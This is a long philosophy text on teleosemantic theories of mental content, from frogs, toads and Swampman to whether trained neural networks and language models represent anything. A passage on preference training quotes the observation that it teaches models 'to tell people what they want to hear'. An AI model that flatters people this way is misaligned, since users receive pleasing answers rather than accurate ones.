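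The two replies are more alike than they seem, since Millikan also relies on the way thoughts combine concepts. They differ over where single concepts such as DEMOCRACY get their content. For Millikan, a basic concept of something in the world is an ability to recognize it as the same thing again, as people recognize cats by sight, by sound or from someone's remark. Such an ability can get its function from learning and doesn't require a definition. This is an advantage, because most people can recognize many things they cannot define.

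The proper-function account does not yet explain why a child who first hears "democracy" in a radio report develops a concept of a system of government rather than of elections. Millikan admits that little is known about how people develop concepts. To keep the argument simple, she assumes that people have special mechanisms for beliefs about the past and for general beliefs.

Michael Rescorla questions whether beliefs and bee dances have enough in common for such an argument. Psychologists need to speak of true and false beliefs, but Rescorla sees no need to speak of true and false dances to explain what bees do. Millikan replies that the truth of a dance explains how the bees come to fly to where the nectar is, and that critics haven't said what else truth explains in psychology. The reply is fair for true dances and successful flights, but it is much less clear whether it extends to a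 belief that may never lead to any action.

Language might supply some of what the child's own history lacks. Shea suggests that the content of beliefs may depend partly on what words mean, and so on how a community uses words and passes them on. In 1984, Millikan made a related suggestion about beliefs concerning the past, and she also treats words as copies with proper functions of their own. The child's concept might then be about democracies because she acquired it with a word that others had long used to keep track of democracies, even if she could not yet tell a democracy from a monarchy.

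## When a part does several useful things at once, which one fixes the content?

Millikan, Neander and Papineau disagree about content even in a case as simple as a frog catching flies. Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them, and some state of the frog's brain guides the snap. That state might mean that a fly is there, that food is there, or just that something small, dark and moving is there. The frog's ancestors got fed because they responded to small, dark, moving things, which were often flies, and flies are food, so their history gives some support to each answer.

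The function that fixes the content determines when a frog's representation is wrong. Suppose a frog snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things, of which 70 are edible, including 40 flies. If its representation means "something small, dark and moving", it is never wrong. If it means "food", it is wrong 30 times, and if it means "fly", it is wrong 60 times.

### What a frog's eye responds to

Philosophers took the example from a famous experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) describes how they recorded signals from single fibers of the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. They placed a frog facing the inside of a gray metal bowl 14 inches across and used a magnet behind the bowl to slide objects over its inner surface. They measured the objects in degrees of the frog's field of view; one degree covered slightly less than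 an eighth of an inch of the bowl.

Nearly all the fibers fell into four groups. One group responded to any sharp edge, moving or still, another only to moving edges, and a third to a drop in light. The group that interested the researchers most, the "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. A fiber in this group did not respond when a dark square wider than its field of view moved in with a straight edge in front, but it responded well if a corner came first. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect.

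The researchers also waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and these fibers did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibers responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers".

The name goes beyond the evidence. The disks and squares were not food, so the experiment shows which visible features excite the fibers, not that the fibers distinguish food from other things. Frogs can't always do so, since Lettvin and colleagues noted that a frog will leap at any small moving object but will starve among food that keeps still. Later recordings found no type of retinal cell in frogs or toads that responds only to prey. Some animals' eyes do part of the sorting, however. *A dedicated visual pathway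 for prey detection in larval zebrafish* reports that some of the cells connecting a young zebrafish's eye to its brain are tuned to stimuli that resemble prey.

### Worms and antiworms

Toads provide better evidence about what happens further inside the brain. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarizes decades of experiments on the common toad. Experimenters moved flat black shapes around a toad at a constant speed and counted how often it turned toward the shapes as if to catch prey. Lengthening a stripe in its direction of movement made it more attractive, within limits, while lengthening it across that direction made it less attractive. The laboratory called the two arrangements "worm" and "antiworm", so the same horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down.

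Certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, make the same distinction. In freely moving toads, these cells fired rapidly at a worm shape just before the toad turned toward it. An antiworm of the same size produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads behave as if prey were present. When the experimenters destroyed a nearby area that normally inhibits the cells, the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms.

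Ewert thinks calling these cells "worm detectors" is misleading, because they respond most strongly to wormlike objects but also respond to others. He prefers "prey detectors". But "prey" could mean animals that are good to eat, or whatever has the shape and movement that make toads attack. The recordings directly support the second meaning, while the first also depends on what such attacks did for the toad's ancestors.

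The choice of description can change whether a toad has made a mistake. Toads snap at the front end of a black stripe moving across a white background, but at the back end of a white stripe moving across a black one, so they usually miss the white stripe. In both cases they snap at the place that has just become darker. Suppose a toad snaps at the back end of a pale worm moving across dark soil and misses. The state that guides the snap is correct if it represents where the scene has just darkened, but wrong if it represents where the worm is.

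### Properties that always occur together

The frog raises at least three problems, which philosophers often discuss as if they were one. Jerry Fodor's problem concerns properties that always occur together. He assumed for simplicity that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at one is then snapping at the other, and is equally useful. Fodor concluded that we can describe the frog's detector as being for flies or for small, dark, moving things, and that nothing in nature makes either description the right one.

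The standard reply appeals to selection *for*, which Sober illustrated with the sorting toy. Suppose every fly in the pond also has an odd number of bristles. If the number makes no difference to whether a frog can see, catch or digest a fly, the frog's detector is not for detecting odd numbers of bristles, even though every fly it has detected had an odd number.

The reply also helps with some artificial contents, such as "a fly or a lead pellet". No pellets flew past ancestral frogs, so catching pellets caused no selection. But someone could object that the frog's ancestors caught things with the property of being *a fly or a pellet*, since every fly has that property. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga agrees with the philosopher Kim Sterelny that this problem is not special to theories of content, because every science has to distinguish real properties from ones that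 philosophers make up by joining unrelated things with "or".

Fodor later relied instead on pairs of properties that cannot occur separately. Every closed figure with three angles has three straight sides, and vice versa, yet thinking of a figure as *triangular* seems different from thinking of it as *trilateral*. Fodor also assumed that laws of nature guarantee that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. He argued that selection cannot favor a response to one property in such a pair over a response to the other.

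According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer depends on whether the two properties have different effects. Hearts and kidneys have different effects, so a parasite that found its hosts by their heartbeat would be responding to hearts and not to kidneys, even if all its hosts had both. Having three angles and having three sides may not differ in their effects. In that case they are arguably one property, and a theory of what representations refer to does not need to separate them. The two thoughts could still differ because one uses the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. This answer is reasonable, but it means that selection does not explain every difference between thoughts.

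But selection *for* doesn't solve the problem of the frog. Unlike the bristles, the prey's small size, dark color and movement made a difference to the frog's ancestors, because they let them see it. Being nutritious also made a difference, because it kept the ancestors alive. All these properties helped cause the selection of the frog's detector.

### The antelope's chain

Neander pointed out in 1995 that this is the usual situation, because selection favors a trait for a whole chain of effects. Her example was a gene that spreads among antelope:

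1. The gene changes the shape of their hemoglobin.
2. The new hemoglobin takes up more oxygen.
3. The extra oxygen allows the antelope to move to higher ground.
4. The higher ground gives them richer pasture in summer.
5. Being better fed, they resist disease, escape predators and attract mates more successfully.
6. They survive longer and leave more offspring, which inherit the gene.

Each step leads to the next, and the gene would not have spread in this way without all of them. If the high pasture had been no richer, the extra oxygen would not have improved the antelope's diet. The hemoglobin's new shape was therefore selected for taking up oxygen, for reaching high ground, for better feeding and for everything that followed. This differs from Fodor's problem because the effects do not always occur together. An antelope in a lowland zoo takes up the extra oxygen but does not reach high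 ground.

The zoo antelope also suggests a way to choose. A vet would find nothing wrong with its hemoglobin, which is doing its own job. Climbing the mountain also takes legs, and using the grass takes a gut. Neander called a part's own contribution its most specific function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports, and Papineau adopted the idea in 1998. To find it, we divide the animal's way of life into smaller and smaller tasks until the part appears as a single component, and then ask what that part does directly. Hemoglobin's most specific function is to take up oxygen.

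The frog's chain is similar. Its detector responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps the frog catch them, and so feed, survive and breed. But here the answer depends on which part we ask about. The detector's immediate task is to respond to small, dark, moving things, while the immediate task of the whole prey-catching system is arguably to get food into the frog. Neander bases content on the part that produces the state, and Millikan gives more weight to the part that uses it.

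For Millikan, the frog's state means that frog food is there. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the presence of food explains how the prey-catching system succeeded. Millikan's requirement that the content explain past successes makes food the content. The system's use of the state wouldn't settle this alone, since we could also describe the system as aiming the frog's tongue at small, dark, moving things.

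Critics reply that this requirement puts too much into the content. An infected fly might have killed the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby, so past successes also depended on the food being uninfected and the crow being absent. The state would then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that the frog's eye would have to pick up a sign carrying this information, and that there is no such sign. But it is hard to see why a moving speck should carry information about food and not about uninfected food. If most flies are uninfected, a speck raises the probability that an uninfected fly is nearby, just as it raises the probability that any fly is. Millikan needs a stricter account of information to keep "food" in the content and exclude "uninfected".

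Neander avoids the problem of the infected fly by denying that the frog's state represents food. The frog's visual system cannot detect whether something is nutritious, but it can detect things that are small, dark and moving, so that is what the state represents. For toads, given the evidence from worms and antiworms, the content would instead be something like "a thing longer in the direction it is moving".

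On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly, but frogs can still be wrong. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region in front of the tectum, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Neander counts these responses as misrepresentations, because a hand is not small.

Her main argument comes from vision science, which explains how a brain works out an object's visible features before it recognizes anything hidden, such as whether the object is edible. An explanation that assigned a content like "food" would skip the stage that scientists want to explain. The experiments on frogs and toads fit this argument well. It is less convincing for the signals that trigger an attack, since researchers such as Ewert also want to explain why toads attack the things they do.

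Other philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between the visible features and the food. Nicholas Agar proposed that the state means "small, dark, moving food", which includes all the properties that mattered to selection. Artiga objects that a list of everything that mattered would be absurdly long. Manolo Martínez proposed that the content is the natural kind that keeps the properties together, in this case the fly.

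Artiga combines Martínez's idea with Millikan's theory. He lists the properties that explain the consumer's past success, then takes the content to be whichever property best explains why the others occur together. Dragonflies, for example, have cells that fire only when a small target moves in a particular direction, and the flights they trigger catch the prey about 95% of the time. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the list would include being a mosquito, being small, being able to fly and being nutritious. Being a mosquito explains the other three properties, but being small doesn't explain being nutritious, so the content is "mosquito". By the same reasoning, a state that sends honeybees to collect water represents water, because being H2O explains why the substance is liquid and cools the hive as it evaporates.

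Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects. Artiga accepts that the content is then "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper" and so on, for which "bug" is a rough translation. He says that a toad's state means "fly", but toads also eat beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, so his method seems to give them an even longer list. If a toad eats a piece of meat that someone dangles in front of it, the method implies that the state that led it to eat was false, because meat is not on the list. That is an odd result when the toad has had a good meal, and "food" fits this case better.

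### The object or the light

Even if we knew which property of the fly mattered, we would still have to explain why the frog's state represents something about the fly rather than about the light that reaches the frog's eye. Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*, where "distal" refers to the distant object, here the fly.

Dretske introduced the problem in 1986 with an ocean bacterium that avoids oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer it down toward the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This is a case of misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is less oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them, they are working perfectly and misrepresent nothing,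 even if the bacterium dies.

The bacterium is an imperfect example of the problem, because a lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnetic field in the way that a fly causes an image. The example also combines the question of distance with the question of which useful property counts. A chair across the room is a clearer example. People who see a chair try to sit on it, which would make no sense if they saw only a pattern of light. A theory that bases content on what a state indicates has to explain why the state represents the chair rather than the light, since it indicates the chair *by* indicating the light.

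A second way of detecting the same thing would not settle what an animal's state represents. If the bacterium could also find the sediment by its darkness, its state might represent low oxygen, but it might instead represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that the animal be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. A dog may learn to expect dinner from a smell, then from the sound of a tin, then from footsteps at six o'clock. No fixed list of smells and sounds covers everything that might come to trigger the dog's state, but every trigger is a sign of dinner, so the state represents dinner.

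The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the dog's death ends its learning, so there is a complete list of the signals that ever came to set off the state, and the state might have represented that list all along. Loewer recognized that Dretske could count routes the dog could have learned. But a signal the dog never learned about played no part in giving the state its function, so this reply would make content depend on the dog's abilities as well as its history.

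The means–end condition in Neander's definition deals with the problem without requiring learning. The frog's state represents the speck because the frog responds to the speck by responding to the light, and not the reverse. The same condition applies to the bacterium, which responds to the Earth's magnetic field by responding to the field immediately around it. If the bacterium represents anything, it represents the direction of the Earth's field. The bar magnet then causes an error about that direction, not about oxygen.

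Critics have argued that Neander's condition can count too much as perceptual content. Suppose an insect turns red when its body is rich in potassium, and a toad that needs potassium catches these insects only when they are red. The toad's eyes respond to the potassium by responding to the red, so the condition implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. Neander wanted to keep hidden properties of this kind out of perception. The frog's food does not raise the same problem, because being nutritious does not make a fly look small and dark, but the toad example shows that her answers to the two problems can conflict. Garson has suggested that she would do better to adopt a strategy like Dretske's.

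Millikan's answer is that light does not feed frogs. But frogs couldn't have caught flies without light, so light also helps explain their success. Artiga replies that we should assume the state has occurred and ask what else had to be true for the snap to succeed. A fly had to be within reach, whereas light was needed earlier, to produce the state. This is a good reply, and it makes distance much less of a problem for theories that explain content by how a state is used.

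When Ewert and colleagues varied the size and distance of squares circling a freely moving toad, cells in the retina responded to the angle a square took up in the toad's view, but cells in the tectum, a part of the brain, responded to its real size. A 1-centimeter square 10 centimeters away takes up the same angle, about 5.7 degrees, as a 2-centimeter square 20 centimeters away. In toads that a drug had immobilized, both kinds of cell had responded to the angle. The result in moving toads makes it more plausible that the tectal cells represent something about the object, but it doesn't prove it. A determined skeptic can still say that they represent a complicated combination of images and cues to distance.

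### The kimu

In a story Paul Pietroski made up in 1992, the visible property and the useful one are very different. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The climbers escape them and leave more offspring, which is the only reason the mutation spreads.

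Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they like seeing red. But B succeeded in the past because there were no snorf where the kimu were heading. On Millikan's theory, B therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way", and the kimu do not represent red. Yet they may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one in front of them, and they would approach a red flag even if someone planted it among a crowd of snorf.

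Millikan accepts the implication and replies that we must distinguish what causes a representation from what it represents, since otherwise a tortoise could never think "food this way". Nobody can see that a plant is nutritious, so that property cannot directly cause a perception. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise without needing a better reason. Price's account also makes the kimu's response to the red flag harder to understand, because it implies that they walk up to a crowd of snorf while representing the place as free of them.

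On Neander's theory, B represents red because the kimu's eyes respond to red. That seems right for B. The theory doesn't explain the tortoise's thought about food, but that thought need not be a perception, and Neander's definition covers only perceptions.

Papineau's theory could give either answer, depending on which selection process favored the desire. If natural selection gave the kimu an inborn desire to climb toward red things because climbing kept them away from snorf, then they want to avoid snorf. If each kimu learned to climb because seeing red was rewarding, then learning favored its desire, and it wants to see red.

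The table compares the three theories. An asterisk marks an answer that seems to follow from the theory but that the sources do not attribute to its author.

| | Frog | Bacterium | Kimu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is there | Less oxygen this way | Fewer snorf this way |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is there | The Earth's magnetic field points this way* | Red is there |
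| Papineau in 1998 | No determinate content | No determinate content* | Red if the desire is learned, no snorf if it is inborn* |
| Papineau in 2016 | Food is there* | Less oxygen this way* | Same as in 1998* |

### Doing without a single answer

Papineau changed his mind about creatures that do not have separate beliefs and desires. In 1998 he thought the states of such creatures have no determinate content, so there is no fact about whether the frog's state means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". By 2016 he had extended his theory to these creatures, basing content on the specific function of the system that produces and uses the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics dispute whether specific functions are definite enough to fix content.

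Others think that the frog's state has no single content. Daniel Dennett regarded this as harmless. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that this lack of a single content resembles ordinary vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but some men are clearly bald or clearly not. When a healthy frog snaps at a fly, its state is correct whether it means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". When a frog with a damaged brain snaps at a hand, its state is wrong on all three readings. Only cases like the pellet have no definite answer. Bergman adds that his view explains why philosophers have argued about the frog for so long.

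We could go further and deny that the bacterium represents anything. Shea's theory gives a reason to, because it requires a system to produce its outcome in response to different kinds of input. On his account, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this requirement, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. A bacterium that steers only by its magnets responds to one kind of input, so it fails the requirement as the first plant does.

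Whether we can accept indeterminacy in frogs depends on whether it would spread to people. Someone who learns that a grape is plastic stops trying to eat it, even though it looks the same, but may still want it as a decoration. The belief that it is food and the belief that it is small and round lead to different actions, so they can be distinguished on a theory like Papineau's. Because a frog simply snaps, it has no comparable way of separating the two.

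Artiga thinks this leaves too much indeterminate, because many states in human brains are more like the frog's than like beliefs. They do one job in a longer process, and the person's beliefs and desires don't direct them. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that deciding whether these cells represent an edge in the image or the boundary of an object requires connecting them to particular tasks. If the cells contribute to several tasks, there may be several good answers. A neuroscientist could accept that, as long as the answers agreed on most of the cases in which the cells go wrong.

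## Do the parts of a trained neural network have proper functions?

Evolution and experience shape the cells of a visual cortex, while a training procedure shapes an artificial neural network. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections between them. Lucie points to a unit in the middle, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her.

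If an etiological theory applies to SmartCredit, the bank may be wrong. The unit could have a proper function of its own, and its output could represent something about Lucie, perhaps falsely. Whether such a theory applies depends on how training works.

### One weight, one step

Each connection in a network has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The usual way to train a network is *gradient descent*, which changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error.

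The smallest possible network has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose the weight is 0.2 and the input is 1, so the output is 0.2, but the correct output, or *target*, is 1. If we measure error by squaring the difference between output and target, one step of training goes like this:

error = (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

slope = 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6

new weight = 0.2 − 0.1 × (−1.6) = 0.36

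The slope is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. Here it is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. The 0.1 is the step size, which an engineer chooses. After this step the error is about 0.41. The next step takes the weight to 0.488, and later steps bring it closer to 1. If something pushed the weight above 1, the slope would become positive and the next step would bring the weight back down. In a large network, the computer finds a slope for every weight and changes them all at once.

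Gradient descent uses the slope of the error in a single network to work out how to change its weights. The change doesn't depend on one copy of the network doing better than others. An engineer could instead imitate natural selection by making three copies of the network, with a weight set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, testing them all, and making new copies of the best.

### Does this history give a weight a function?

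Millikan's definition begins with copying. The weight of 0.36 is not a copy of the weight of 0.2, because the two differ in value, the one feature that matters, so the first trained network lacks the ancestry the definition requires. If a company later installs the finished network on thousands of machines because the original worked well, the weights on those machines are copies and meet the definition, as the factory's new conveyor belts did.

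The parts of a trained network might have derived proper functions. People designed gradient descent to reduce error, so its products could derive the function of keeping error low. The function would then depend partly on someone's intentions, which is less of a problem in a theory of machines than in a theory of human thought. The engineers' intentions also don't settle what individual weights are for, since nobody meant any particular weight to do any particular job.

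Sober's idea of selection *for* an effect partly applies to neural network training. Running a network produces an output and also warms the computer's chips, but the warmth doesn't affect the error, so it has no influence on the weights. We can therefore explain a weight's value by its effect on the error and not by its other effects. But Neander's definition also requires selection to have favored one genotype over others, and a single training run has neither genotypes nor a population.

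Garson's differential persistence doesn't fit well either. Training changes the value of each weight, but every weight normally lasts until the end rather than outlasting a competitor for some common resource.

Of the processes that give parts functions, learning from feedback is the closest to training a network. It is one of Shea's stabilizing processes and the basis of Dretske's recruitment. But the comparison with the rat is inexact. The rat pressed the lever before a pellet strengthened the connection responsible for the press. The network had never produced an output of 0.36 before the weight change that led to it, so the success of that output cannot explain the change.

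However, past success can explain why a weight *stays* at a useful value. Training on varied examples keeps changing the weights slightly, and later steps reverse changes that make the outputs worse. A weight that affects nothing also has a slope of zero and stays where it started, but training would not correct a change to it. Similarly, selection maintains a zebra's stripes but not an emu's wings. Etiological theorists usually claim only that functions explain why traits persist, so this kind of history may be enough for their account.

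In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare training with evolution. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing training error, because configurations that reduce error are more likely to survive. Mutations are random, while training moves weights toward lower error, but they think this difference doesn't matter because both processes create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

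They are right that randomness doesn't matter, since neither Millikan's definition nor Neander's requires variation to be random. The lack of rivals is the more serious difference, and their reply doesn't address it. Their conclusion is easier to defend by comparing training with learning.

Reducing error is also too general a function to determine much about what a part represents. Every useful weight helps reduce error, just as every useful organ helps an animal survive. To say what Lucie's unit is for, we would have to find its specific contribution, such as responding to a pattern of late payments.

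### What counts as success?

SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored. Its error in each case was the difference between its score and the assessor's, regardless of whether the borrower repaid. If the assessors had regularly underrated people like Lucie, SmartCredit would have reduced its error by repeating their mistake. Its training therefore gives us some reason to say that 550 represents the score an assessor would have given Lucie, rather than how likely she is to repay a loan.

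Cappelen and Dever use functions to explain only part of what SmartCredit's outputs mean. Their general strategy is to take theories of content designed for people and remove whatever applies only to people. To explain why an output means "high risk", they adapt Saul Kripke's theory of reference, which is based on causal history. They adapt teleosemantics to explain *predication*, which here means applying "high risk" to Lucie.

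In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to a simpler system. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Mallory used Word2Vec, an early program that produces embeddings by training a small network to predict which words occur near one another.

Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "cat" describes how people use the word "cat", not cats themselves. Embeddings also follow something like the bees' mapping rule, because certain changes to an embedding correspond to changes in what it represents. In a well-known example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives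 roughly the numbers for "queen". Mallory's conclusion fits the training, since only the occurrence of words affected the error.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn a similar task: predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Many then go through a second stage, in which human reviewers compare pairs of answers. A separate network learns to predict the reviewers' preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the language model.

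Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the two stages set different conditions for success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard. A model that still names Warsaw fails if its task is to identify the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

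Williams uses Shea's stabilizing processes to choose between these tasks. In the first stage, a false continuation brings no penalty if it is the likely one, so the model's task is to produce probable text. In the second stage, reviewers may reject an answer *because* it is false, so truth can help explain why the model answers as it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and in a later restatement they call this their most straightforward argument that language models can represent the world.

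The argument depends on what the reviewers reward. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the second stage trains models, in effect, "to tell people what they want to hear". A reviewer who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer the answer "Warsaw". When true answers bring approval, the approval strengthens the habits that produced them, in a chain like the one that began with the antelope's hemoglobin. There is a good case for including truth in the conditions for success if reviewers check the facts, but a much weaker one if they go by how an answer sounds.

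### Predicting text or tracking the world

Even if a model's overall task is to predict text, some of its parts could have the function of tracking the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first represent the correct capital city and then adjust its answer away from it. A part can have a different function from the whole, just as a heart is for pumping even though selection favored hearts for helping animals to reproduce.

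But a model could also predict "Warsaw" simply because the word often occurs near "Poland" and "capital". *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the philosopher Ruyant concludes that language models represent appropriate uses of language, not the world. What training rewards doesn't settle the matter, because both methods could produce the same predictions.

Whether the words a model writes have meaning is a separate question. Grindrod (2024) argues that we should answer it with theories of linguistic meaning, such as Millikan's, instead of theories of mental content. On Millikan's theory, people keep reproducing a word because of what it does for speakers and hearers. "Warsaw" might therefore refer to a city when a model writes it, whatever is happening inside the model. Similarly, someone who reads French aloud without understanding it may still be saying meaningful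 words.

### What a component does and what it was trained to do

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers trained separate programs, called *probes*, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match that board.

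The probes show that the network's activity carries information about the board. The alterations show that the network uses this activity to choose moves, so the activity has a causal-role function. Neither result shows directly that training produced the activity *because* it tracked the board, as a proper function requires. But the experiments are good indirect evidence of this, for the same reason that Harvey's were. Activity that tracks 64 squares and guides legal moves is unlikely to arise by accident, and tracking the board is an effective way to predict which moves are legal.

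Othello is an unusually favorable case. The board determines which moves are legal, so tracking it greatly helps a network trained only on lists of moves to predict the next one. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that prediction alone is most likely to produce representations of something beyond text in such rule-governed domains. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, which makes the game a poor guide to how models handle facts about the world, such as facts about Poland.

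Williams describes an experiment in which researchers found that language models answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a certain list of numbers to their internal activity, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers as the model was about to output "China", it output "Beijing" instead. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but it often produced the right city or at least moved it up the ranking. We could say that the component that adds these numbers turns countries into capitals, or that it turns a country's name into a word that commonly goes with it.

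Williams proposes deciding between these descriptions by adjusting a model's internal activity in two ways, once to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and once to match the pairs of words that occur together most often. The two sets of pairs probably differ for Australia and Nigeria, whose best-known cities, Sydney and Lagos, are not their capitals. Whichever adjustment improves the model's performance more would show which pattern it relies on. For a model trained only to predict the next word, "performance" has to mean predicting probable text, not giving true answers.

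In an earlier experiment that did half of this, researchers pushed the internal activity of two models away from the values that matched a city's real location. The models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. Williams objects that the researchers counted true answers even though the models had learned only to predict text, and that the researchers did not test the rival explanation based on word patterns.

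Even the full experiment would show only what explains a finished model's success. An etiological theory also requires that the same thing explained the model's success during training. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test on versions of the model saved at different points in training.

Researchers did follow the history of one small network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how it learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. At first it memorized the examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new problems. Later it developed a general method that places numbers around a circle, and then it lost the components it had used for memorizing. This kind of evidence comes much closer to showing what training preserved a component for.

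### Does teleosemantics assume what it explains?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that training produces *statistical encodings*, which compress patterns in data, as word embeddings do. For Wu, full representation also requires that the state stand for something, that the system use it in a way that depends on what it stands for, and that the system's own organization be able to register when the state is wrong. Wu thinks that theories such as Dretske's assume a system already organized in the right way. For example, the system must be able to connect a state to behavior before learning can recruit that state.

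That assumption doesn't make Dretske's theory circular. The rat's brain could connect the state L to pressing before any training without L representing anything. Likewise, a network can start with random weights and still have slopes for training to follow. Wu is right that teleosemantics needs some machinery in place first, but that machinery doesn't have to represent anything.

Wu requires a system to register its own errors. After training, a model with no other source of information could not discover that Poland had moved its capital. But teleosemantics has never required a part to detect its own failures, and a damaged pineal gland doesn't detect them either. Reynolds treats having content and being able to correct new mistakes as separate achievements. A model that runs the code it has written, reads the error message and revises the code can correct some of its mistakes, whatever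 its internal states represent.

Text-trained models do depend on representation in another way, because the people who wrote the text were already representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that human thoughts often depend on other people too. Most of us have never encountered enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. They accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending *completely* on such sources.

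They see a closer parallel to animals in recent networks that control robots, since training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. But these networks learn partly from recorded movements. If the error measures only how closely a robot matches a recording, the problem with SmartCredit arises again, since the robot could achieve a low error by repeating a movement that dropped the cup.

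## Would an exact copy with no history have functions or thoughts?

Training gives the parts of a network a history, even if philosophers disagree about which functions result from that history. Some of the best-known objections to etiological theories concern creatures with no relevant history.

Boorse imagined one such case in 1976 as a counterexample to Wright's formula. A population of rabbits comes into existence when scattered matter happens to fall together. The rabbits have no ancestors and nobody made them, but Boorse claimed we could still say what their parts were for.

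In the most famous case, from 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning reduces him to his elements. By coincidence, a dead tree nearby turns into his exact physical replica. This replica, Swampman, goes home to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to carry on writing philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case was a possible objection to Davidson's own theory of content, which relied on history but not on functions. Davidson accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts at first, but could acquire them in time by dealing with the world.

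Two years later, Millikan asked readers to suppose that drifting molecules suddenly form an exact double of them. Under Millikan's definition, the double's eyes are not for finding its way about, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching is not for anything. This is because the double is not a copy in the sense the definition requires. The same accident would have given it the same nose even if the reader's nose had been longer.

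### The objection to functions and the objection to thoughts

Applied to functions, the objection runs as follows:

1. Swampman's heart is physically just like Davidson's and does the same things in the same kind of body.
2. Parts that are alike in these ways have the same functions.
3. Davidson's heart has the function of pumping blood.
4. So Swampman's heart has that function too, despite having no history.
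5. Etiological theories imply that it does not, so they are false.

The version for thoughts has the same structure:

1. Swampman's brain is physically just like Davidson's and guides his body through the same surroundings in the same way.
2. If two creatures are alike in these ways and one has thoughts, so does the other.
3. Davidson has thoughts.
4. So Swampman has thoughts too, despite having no history.
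5. Teleosemantics implies that he does not, so it is false.

Both arguments are valid, so etiological theorists have to reject premise 2 each time. This is fairly easy for functions, because they can still say that Swampman's heart pumps blood and that he will die if it stops. They deny only that the heart is *for* pumping. Rejecting premise 2 for thoughts means that when Swampman steps around a puddle, he doesn't believe that it is wet or want to keep his feet dry, which is much harder to accept because he will explain, if asked, why he stepped around it.

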